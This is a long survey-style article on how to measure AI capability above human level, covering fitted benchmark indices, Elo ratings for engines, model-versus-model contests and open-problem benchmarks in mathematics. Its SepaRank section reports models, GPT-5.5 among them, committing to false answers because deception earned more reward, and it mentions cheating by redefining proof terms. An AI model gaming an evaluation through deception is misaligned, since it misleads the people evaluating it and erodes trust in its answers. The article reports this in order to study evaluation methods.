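Most groups also have only two to four scores. The domain experts' position is based on two results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the expert figure for MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues partly guessed. The committee's position is based on the pooled FrontierMath result and a rate of agreement between finance experts, which isn't a test score.

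The top performers are a champion at GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a set of competition problems called MATH. Leading models already score 98% or more on a sample of the same problems, so the medallist's score can hardly explain why this group is so far above GPT-5, and the GeoBench score presumably does. The forecast for "top performers" may therefore depend largely on how well one person recognises places.

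### One number for uneven abilities

The problem with the human groups comes from an assumption that also affects comparisons between models. A single scale works only if a system that solves harder tasks also solves easier ones, whatever the subject. People roughly follow this pattern within a field, but AI systems often don't.

Lee's breakdown of the index shows that the order of two models can depend on the subject tested. GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 overall and scored 170 on a version built from mathematics benchmarks. But on a version for software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. Fable 5.1 could therefore be the better choice for a programmer even with a 99% probability that Astra is "more capable". That percentage is the probability of the order on the combined scale, given the statistical model's assumptions, and doesn't show whether one scale is enough.

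Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their fit. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench. They cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second dimension in the same data and used the name "Claudiness" for its combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks determines how much each of these strengths counts. Splitting a coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make coding count about twice as much in the fit, even though the questions stayed the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to use results for individual questions. Using several dimensions of ability would also help, but it would no longer give a single ranking or a single date at which AI passes an expert.

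### The top of the scale and the size of its units

The index has no maximum score, but it can measure only as far as its hardest useful tests. If a system solved every item on every benchmark, any sufficiently high capability would fit the data. The system's published score would then depend mostly on the penalty for extreme values or, in a Bayesian fit, on the prior.

No finite ability gives a probability of exactly 100% in the formula, so analysts can clip a perfect score to a slightly lower number. The number they choose affects the estimated ability. With the simple formula at the start of this section, a score of 99% puts a system 4.6 units above the test, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) raises this problem for the new version of the index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem will become more serious as leading systems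 get perfect scores on more tests.

Very low scores cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since hardly any model had done well on them. When every system fails a task, the scores don't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far too hard, so tasks that no person has solved can extend the scale only once some AI system solves them.

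The units are harder to defend than the ranking. Under the formula, a ten-point gain in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, but it need not add the same amount of useful ability or take the same effort to achieve. Stretching the top of the scale would leave the ranking unchanged but show a different rate of progress.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar fitted scale to estimate how fast AI prices fall once quality is taken into account. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions models might have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between them changed enough to shift the estimated annual fall by 0.49 log points. A trend such as 14 points a year may therefore be less stable than the ranking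 of models.

Points also have no plain meaning in terms of the work a model can do. Epoch AI explains a gap of 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which helps only people who have used both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, a result nobody could have inferred from a score of 174.

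### Scales that describe what a task demands

ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, defines its levels by what a question requires. It uses the 18 scales that Romero and colleagues later tried to calibrate to the world population. Most of the scales cover abilities, including understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The others cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale has a written rubric with examples, starting at level 0.

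A language model, GPT-4o, used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. A question about the treatment of a rare disease might get a high level for knowledge and a low one for reasoning. The ratings are based on the questions themselves, so they stay the same when new AI systems appear, whereas new results can change the estimated difficulty of every test in the ECI.

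The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Each model therefore gets a profile instead of a single score, so a reader can see whether it fails because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly.

The researchers also tested whether the ratings could predict success on new questions. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor on the 18 ratings and the model's past successes and failures, then tested it on other questions, including whole benchmarks left out of the training data. For GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. That figure should be compared with the model's success rate, since always predicting success would be right 75% of the time for a model that solves 75% of the questions. The ratings also predicted success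 on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on the wording of the questions, which is more convincing evidence that they are useful.

ADeLe's levels continue above the best humans only in principle. The highest rubric level is open-ended, so it can include both a question for a leading specialist and one that no living person could answer. Further levels would be easy to define for some demands, such as the volume of material, which could grow tenfold with each level. For reasoning or social understanding, somebody would have to describe what a task far beyond the best human thinkers requires, and a rater would have to recognise such a task. Until further levels are defined, two systems that solve everything below the top level would look alike.

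### Definitions of intelligence without people

Some researchers have tried to leave people out from the start. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives out rewards within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. An agent scores highly if it does well in many different environments. The formula would apply to a person, a chess program or something far more capable than either.

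Nobody can calculate this score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Researchers can approximate the measure by running an agent in a random sample of small programs, but most of these are trivial or meaningless. The environments in which a superhuman system might outdo people are probably complex, so each gets very little weight.

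Hernández-Orallo had proposed a more practical version of the idea around 2000. In his test, people or programs continue sequences of letters, and he calculated the difficulty of each sequence from the length and running time of the program needed to generate it. The calculation needs no human data, and people did find the more complex sequences harder. But a program written for such sequences could do well without being able to do anything else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later built a prototype in which the test-taker had to learn to collect rewards in small artificial worlds. In a 2011 trial, a simple learning program scored about as well as people did, although it was plainly far less intelligent.

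## Ratings from contests between AI systems

Fixed tests run out of hard items as AI systems improve, and a scale fitted to many of them eventually has the same problem. Chess avoids this problem because stronger opponents make the game harder. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the mid-2000s, and testers can still measure how much each new version improves.

### From graded moves to matches between engines

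Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* imagines researchers in 1970 testing chess programs that still lose to grandmasters. They could ask grandmasters to grade moves and check how often a program finds the one they rated best. Manheim thinks this would have ranked programs well for decades and failed in the late 1990s, when grandmasters' choices were no longer always the moves that win games. A program that found a better move than the grandmaster would have lost a mark, as a system does on an item with a faulty answer key.

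The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has ranked chess programs since the 1980s, played them against each other and used games against people to set the overall level of its ratings. Games against people became rare as programs became too strong for them, and today's lists rely on games between programs.

The lists use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, then

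expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 76% against one rated 200 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. The expected score follows the same S-shaped curve as in the fitted scales, with an opponent in place of a test item. A tester finds the ratings that make the observed scores most probable.

Games against people can show that two engines are both superhuman, but they are a very poor way to find out which is better. Suppose one engine is rated 800 points above a grandmaster and another 1,000 points above. The grandmaster should score about 1% against the first and 0.3% against the second. If no game ends in a draw, the grandmaster would have to play each engine more than 1,100 times before the difference between those scores reached two standard errors. When the engines play each other, the stronger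 one should score 76%, and about 11 games are enough.

### How engine ratings relate to human ones

The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would change none of its predictions. The chess site Lichess warns that ratings compare players only within the same pool. In May 2026, the engine-testing team CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list. Its list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, rated the newer Stockfish 18 at 4103. The 311-point gap doesn't measure the improvement between versions, because the two lists cover different games and different sets of opponents.

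Comparing engines with people requires aligning their rating scales. To align them, the Swedish association lowered the ratings on its list several times, including by 100 points in 2000, because its top programs were rated too high relative to human players. Engines have since improved so much that new games against people would provide little information.

Chess enthusiasts have proposed conflicting conversions from engine ratings to human ratings. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one participant multiplies the CCRL rating by 0.70 and adds 840 to estimate a rating on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. This gives an engine with a CCRL rating of 3400 a human rating of 3220. Another enthusiast's table puts the same engine at 2926, not far above the strongest human player. The gap between engines and people is therefore uncertain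 by hundreds of points, whereas testers can measure the gaps between engines to within about ten or twenty.

Draws cause a different problem at the top of the scale. Chess is almost certainly a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so strong engines draw most of their games against each other. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 played 3,000 games against its nearest rival, Reckless. It won 579, drew 2,114 and lost 307, a score of 54.5%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 32 points. It won 65% of the games that were not draws, which would correspond to a lead of 110 points. The draws therefore shrink the lead by more than two thirds.

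Draws shrink rating gaps more as engines approach perfect play. Suppose an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 10%. It scores 45%, which puts it about 35 rating points behind. An engine that loses only 1% and draws the rest is about 3.5 points behind, so a tenfold reduction in losses raises the rating by only about 31 points. Testers can get fewer draws by starting games from unbalanced positions, but the rating gaps then depend partly on the positions they choose.

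The ratings also don't measure how far the engines are from perfect play. If progress on a rating list slows, the engines may be close to perfect play, or they may share a weakness that none of them can exploit.

### Models that set each other problems

Most work has no clear way to win, like checkmate in chess, and Manheim doubts that superhuman ability can be measured in such areas. But mathematicians in 16th-century Italy turned problem-solving into a contest. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

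*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 language models write 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve one another's. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) held 918 duels between 18 models, using puzzles in the form of short programs. The solver has to find an input that makes the program return "true", so anyone can check a solution by running the program. The model that sets a puzzle must also supply a solution. If that solution is wrong, the opponent gets the point. If it is correct and the opponent fails to solve the puzzle, the model that set it gets the point.

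Contests like these can become harder without humans writing new problems. In MathDuels, at least one of the three best older solvers failed 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other models. But 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them, so they did not help rank those solvers. In The Token Games, models failed to win 83.7% of the rounds in which they set the puzzle. In most of these rounds the opponent solved the puzzle, and in the rest the puzzle-setter's own solution was wrong.

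A model can also make a puzzle hard by starting from the answer. It might multiply two large primes and ask its opponent to find them, which takes little skill. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles in The Token Games involved cryptography. Three reference models solved only 45% of all the cryptography puzzles, compared with 94% of the puzzles about manipulating digits. Some of the cryptography puzzles may have required ingenuity, but a win doesn't show whether the model was better at reasoning or just knew the answer in advance.

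MathDuels also depends on a judge. GPT-5.4 decided which problems were valid and which disputed answers were correct, but it was also a contestant and ranked as the best solver. Xu and colleagues repeated the checks on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed on 97.5% of decisions to keep or exclude a problem. This makes favouritism unlikely, but the two models could still miss the same errors, especially in problems too hard for either of them.

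### A contest without a judge

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to remove both the judge and the advantage of private information. They argue that absolute scales are bound to fail above human ability, because examiners weaker than the systems cannot tell which questions would distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, or what the correct answers are. They would therefore let the systems find these questions. They reject the usual kind of AI judge because it would have to be at least as capable as the contestants and resist manipulation by them.

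In their protocol, SepaRank, one model writes a question with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, and commits to one of them. Several other models see the question and each report a probability *p* that the committed answer is 1. The rewards are as follows:

proposer's reward = 4 × the variance of the solvers' probabilities

solver's loss = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is the committed answer. The solver's loss is the Brier score, and a solver minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual confidence. A solver that reports 90% loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while one that reports 50% loses 0.25 either way. The proposer is rewarded only for questions that divide the solvers, so it gets nothing for a question that defeats them all.

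| Type of question | Probabilities from five solvers | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0 |
| Private ("Am I thinking of 0 or 1?") | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Hard for some | 90%, 90%, 90%, 20%, 20% | 0.47 |

The second row shows the protection against private information. If solvers recognise that they can't know the answer, they all report 50% and the question scores nothing. The same applies if the proposer multiplies two huge primes and asks whether the last digit of the smaller one is above 5. But this only works if solvers recognise when they don't know the answer. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average loss was 0.388, so it would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

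The contest needs no judge because the answer the proposer commits to counts as correct, even if it is false. Solvers therefore have to predict the proposer's answer, which is usually but not always the true one.

To rank the models, Han and colleagues standardise each one's reward as a proposer and its performance as a solver relative to the other contestants. They average the two scores and add up the averages over all rounds. Proposers might earn easy rewards by separating very weak models from all the others, so the protocol gradually selects the better-performing models more often as solvers. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* also describes a version with Elo ratings, in which two proposers put questions to the same group of solvers and the proposer whose questions divide the group more wins.

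In a test of SepaRank, 11 models played ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. Proposers wrote questions in ordinary language in one version and short programs that return 0 or 1 in the other. GPT-5.5 came first in the program version with a score of 12.9, followed by GPT-5.4 with 9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max with 3.3, while GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9, according to *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, arxiviq's summary of the SepaRank paper. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93, and SepaRank scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks.

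These results show that the method can rank current models in a sensible order without human questions or a judge, but not that it works beyond human ability. The published sample questions include whether France shares a land border with Brazil and how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". People wrote the benchmarks used for comparison. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, so many reasonable tests would have put them in a similar order. To save money, the researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning, which they suspect is why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly.

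The contest also rewarded deception. In the program version, 87% of proposals committed to the answer the program actually returned, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much. Some solvers trusted the program and others suspected a trick, so their probabilities diverged. According to arxiviq, GPT-5.5 committed to a false answer 41% of the time. It used the same kind of program with a true commitment in one game and a false one in another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked third as a solver but fifth overall, partly because 92% of its programs contained comments, which often explained the computation to the solvers.

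Anticipating an opponent's lies takes some ability, but few people would choose an AI system for medical research on that basis. In the program version, Han and colleagues could count only true commitments, since a computer can run the program and check them. Doing the same for open-ended questions would require a judge, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

Models also learned to copy successful questions. In the ordinary-language version, only 3% of the questions in rounds one to five were duplicates, but by the final five rounds a fifth of them were. A copied question may still distinguish stronger solvers from weaker ones, but the model that copied it has shown little skill in finding where others fail.

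### An exam that people cannot answer

The blog post *Measuring ASI* informally proposes having an AI write an exam for human experts. The questions must be too hard for the experts to answer, even with computers and other AI models, but have answers that people can easily verify once they see them. The AI must also have the correct answers. According to the post, any system that can do this is obviously an artificial superintelligence, meaning one far more intelligent than people.

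The original rules allowed an AI to pass by multiplying two large primes. To prevent this, a later rule required the AI to be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. A commenter suggested that a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, should have to solve it instead. This is a stronger safeguard because a new copy has no access to the first one's reasoning.

The author tried two models in February 2026, and neither succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle was to guess a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble score and a numerical code. People can check that the sentence fits, but the puzzle is hard because Gemini picked the sentence in advance, and other sentences might also fit. Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle was to find the rule behind a list of ten words, but the model's own answer showed that the first word broke the rule.

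SepaRank and this proposed exam use model-written questions for different purposes. SepaRank compares models and needs no human checking, but a high score doesn't show that a model is better than people. The exam would show this directly for the questions in it, but it gives only a pass or a fail, and it is limited to questions whose answers people can verify. Its conclusion is also too broad. The post's example of a good question is an unproven mathematical conjecture, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have set the cycle double cover conjecture, which it solved, even though it scored low on ARC-AGI-3.

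*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which people check only specific alleged errors. One model writes a problem, another answers it, and the first can challenge the answer by pointing to a faulty step or a counterexample. A panel of other models judges the challenge, and if the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. People may be able to check one step of a 50-page proof even when they can't check the whole proof. However, an answer that survives may still be wrong, because the model that could have challenged it may have missed the mistake.

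### Circular results and narrow skills

Single ratings predict results well only if those results are roughly consistent. Suppose system A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

The ranking also depends on which other systems take part. If a copy of C joins the contest and draws with the original, B always beats two of its three opponents and scores 67%, while A always loses to two of its three and scores 33%. B now ranks first and A last, although no system has changed. This matters for contests between language models because they often include several versions of one model. MathDuels, for instance, includes four versions of GPT-5.4. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem with averages over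 tasks, in which redundant tasks get extra weight.

Repeating a tournament doesn't rule out such cycles. Henniger and Poesia ran theirs three times and got very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.95, so luck had little influence on the order. But a stable cycle would recur each time. To find one, a researcher has to compare the results of individual pairs with what the ratings predict.

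It is also unclear how much skill in these contests carries over to other work. Stockfish, for example, has a chess rating but can do nothing except play chess. Language models are much more general, and their ratings from The Token Games correlated fairly well with their results on five established benchmarks (0.69 to 0.84). But setting problems and solving them are partly separate skills. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 was the best solver, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. Marro and colleagues caution that a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily more capable in general, and that the difficulty of its questions can depend on the prompt.

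The top two models in The Token Games differed far more in setting puzzles than in solving them. GPT-5.4 had a rating of 1746 and GPT-5.5 had 1445, a 301-point gap at which the higher-rated model is expected to score 85%. Yet they solved almost the same share of their opponents' valid puzzles, 98.9% and 97.6%, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on four of the five outside benchmarks. When setting puzzles, GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds and GPT-5.5 won 38.2%. Someone who needs a model to solve problems would therefore learn very little from the rating gap.

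## Problems whose answers can be checked but are not yet known

Open problems can show directly that an AI system can do something people can't, whereas contests between AI systems may only rank them. An open problem here is a question whose answer nobody knew when the system was given it. As with factoring large numbers, the test maker only has to be able to recognise a correct answer, not find one.

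Hadamard matrices can be much harder to find than to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A grid with 668 rows was the smallest that mathematicians expected to exist but had never found. To check a proposed grid, a computer compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about a second. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so no computer can try them all. Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved in August 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

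### Proofs that people or computers can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point of a space to a new place. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the map, so no two points can land in the same place. A counterexample therefore consists of a few formulas and two points. Anyone with algebra software can compute the determinant and check whether the two points land in the same place.

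On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had found. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. The problem had been open for 87 years.

Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement, and the proof may run to hundreds of pages. Proof assistants such as Lean make these proofs checkable too. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The formal statement of the result takes up nine lines (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). A mathematician who trusts the kernel has to check that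 those nine lines express the intended result, but doesn't have to read the 199 pages to know that it is true.

The statement of a problem can itself be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that produced Lean proofs about an Erdős problem involving "density", a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. A system could also cheat by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivially true. *FrontierMath Erdős* therefore uses a checking program that accepts a proof only if its statement exactly matches a trusted copy and the proof adds no assumptions.

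### Scores without a maximum

Sometimes the answer gives a score with no upper limit. In factoring, for example, the score can be the size of the largest number that a system can factor. RSA Laboratories published the RSA challenge numbers, which are products of two large primes, as targets for testing factoring methods. Researchers factored the 829-bit number in 2020, and larger ones have 862, 896 and 1,024 bits.

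Factoring a number a few dozen bits longer can take several times as much computing. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best known method, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computing as an 829-bit number, and an 896-bit number takes about 6.7 times as much as the 829-bit number. A 1,024-bit number would take roughly 30 times as much as the 896-bit number. The scale continues well past any human record, and its units correspond to an amount of work, unlike the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

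However, the number of bits depends on the available hardware and the years of human programming in existing factoring software as well as on an AI system's skill, so a fair comparison would have to give every system the same machines and starting software.

### Outcomes in the world as answer keys

An experiment or a later event can also supply the answer, as the hidden end of the video does in DiceBench. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose three-dimensional structures laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Contestants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks) and predict where each amino acid lies. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. DeepMind's AlphaFold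 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in 2020.

CASP scores predicted protein structures against structures measured in the laboratory, which nobody could have worked out from the sequences alone. The accuracy of those measurements therefore limits the test, rather than human skill at prediction. Two laboratories that measure the same protein get slightly different structures, so near the top of the scale it becomes unclear whether a mismatch comes from an error in the prediction or in the experiment.

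Weather forecasts can be checked against the next day's measurements. Each day brings new test items that no system can have memorised, and they are about as hard as the old ones, so it is easy to compare systems released years apart.

Testers can use elections, prices and other events in the same way, but chance plays a larger part in them, so testers need many questions. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Under the Brier score, which SepaRank also uses, the first forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per event, while its standard deviation across events is about 0.09. Testers would need about 340 independent events for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. They may also have to wait a long time, since they can't score a forecast about 2036 until then.

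### UQ's unanswered questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users answer each other's questions on subjects from number theory to mythology. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 of the sites and used simple rules to remove about 99% of them. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to suggest that people cared about it.

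GPT-4o then tried to answer each of the remaining 33,916 questions, and a reasoning model such as o4-mini judged the results. The judge kept a question only if it was clear, objective and solvable in principle, with an estimated chance of at most 40% that GPT-4o's answer was correct and at most 70% that experts could solve it. Human reviewers helped select the final 500 questions from the 7,685 that remained. Many are mathematical, but others ask, for example, for help identifying a science fiction book that someone partly remembers.

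UQ has no answer key, so language models screen the answers before people look at them. They check facts and logic, judge the same answer several times, and combine the verdicts by a vote. Nie and colleagues tested this approach on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare the verdicts with official answers. Accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini through o4-mini to o3. But high accuracy is easier to reach in judging, because a judge that rejects every answer is right 85% of the time if 85% of the answers are wrong.

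The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of UQ's 500 questions, or about 75, but an answer can pass and still be wrong. Suppose a model answers 25 questions correctly, and the screening passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 20 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones pass. Together they cover about 13.5% of the questions, and fewer than a third of them are right. Nie and colleagues say that the screening is often wrong and mainly serves to reject bad answers. Experts then review the remaining answers on a public website, and they have confirmed some as correct.

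A question may go unanswered on Stack Exchange for two years because it is extremely hard, or because the few people who could answer it never saw it. An AI system that answers it helps the person who asked either way, but the system goes beyond what people can do only if the question was extremely hard.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI tried to make sure that people had really attempted the problems in its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. This benchmark is separate from the main FrontierMath set, whose answers are known. It started as a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026 and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board rates how much a solution would matter, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a breakthrough as something the median mathematician would want to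 know about even if it were outside their own area.

Every problem has its own checking program. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry, and a computer can quickly test whether a proposed polynomial has it. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number, which no program can confirm directly, so the checker runs the proposed method on numbers that have no known solution and are too large to search by brute force. Success is strong evidence that the method works, but it isn't a proof.

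In Epoch AI's January *FrontierMath* announcement, contributing mathematicians guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each problem. They guessed one to four weeks for the easiest problems and three to ten years for the hardest. These estimates resemble METR's time horizon, except that nobody has finished the tasks. The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

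Epoch AI gives each leading model four attempts per problem and lets it search the web and write and run code. Epoch AI removes solved problems from the benchmark, so it doesn't publish percentage scores. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem solved by AI was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. It was rated Moderately Interesting, and Brian and Larson had tried several times to solve it without success.

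It can be difficult to decide whether humans or AI solved a problem. A team working with AI found the degree-23 polynomial in August 2026, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

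Failures are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checker could accept, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large. It has also removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. The benchmark leaves out most of mathematics, since each answer has to be an object or an algorithm.

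*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids some of these difficulties by asking for a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair item. However, a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, for instance because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs.

In the official test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran many further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the total to five and cost more than $220,000. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 per attempt, but proved each of two others in only one of three attempts. A single attempt per problem can therefore understate what a model can do, but the five successes took far more computing than the official two.

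### ASI-Bench

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, released in August 2026) contains 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and astronomy to robotics and medicine, each with data, a goal and a program that scores the results. The tasks have reference solutions, so they aren't open problems, even though the benchmark is named after artificial superintelligence. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or more than 500 hours per finished project, although this includes work on some of the 1,300 ideas they started with.

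Each project comes in four versions that differ only in what the system is told. In one project, the system has to predict how a physical quantity will change across a surface. In the first version, it gets the governing equation and a step-by-step procedure for solving it. In the second, it gets only the class of equation and the numerical methods to use. In the third, it gets only the measurements and the goal. The fourth adds plausible but irrelevant information.

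| Version | Guidance | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| B2 | Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| B3 | Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| B4 | Goal and data, plus distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the detailed procedure accounts for nearly all of the fall in scores. Removing the method as well lowers scores by only another 2.5 points on average, and the best system did slightly better without it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method. This is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute to the fall. A system that follows the experts' procedure will tend to make the same small choices as the reference solution. Without that procedure, it may make different but sensible choices and get a result that matches less well.

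ASI-Bench measures how much help AI systems need to reach results that people have already reached. This helps show how far research can be automated. But if every system scored 100, the benchmark couldn't show which was better at finding something new.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

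The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of all the problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Since one error can affect several results, the manuscripts aren't 722 independent successes. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

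The model's 6% success rate on 4,000 open problems depends on which problems OpenAI put on the list, though the same rate would be astonishing for a mathematician who spent a few hours on each. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%. A different list, a larger budget or a looser rule for counting partial progress could explain the gap. The weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was also an exception to the usual procedure, and presumably took far more than three hours of computing.

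### How much of mathematics AI has solved

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) gives a better idea of the scale, because nobody at an AI company chose its list of problems. It ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people working closely with them, had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

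| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

The rates for the first two rows are based on only a few recent solutions, so the difference between 96 and 39 may be luck. The overall increase is far too large to be luck, and Binder writes that it would be unprecedented even if several of the proofs were flawed.

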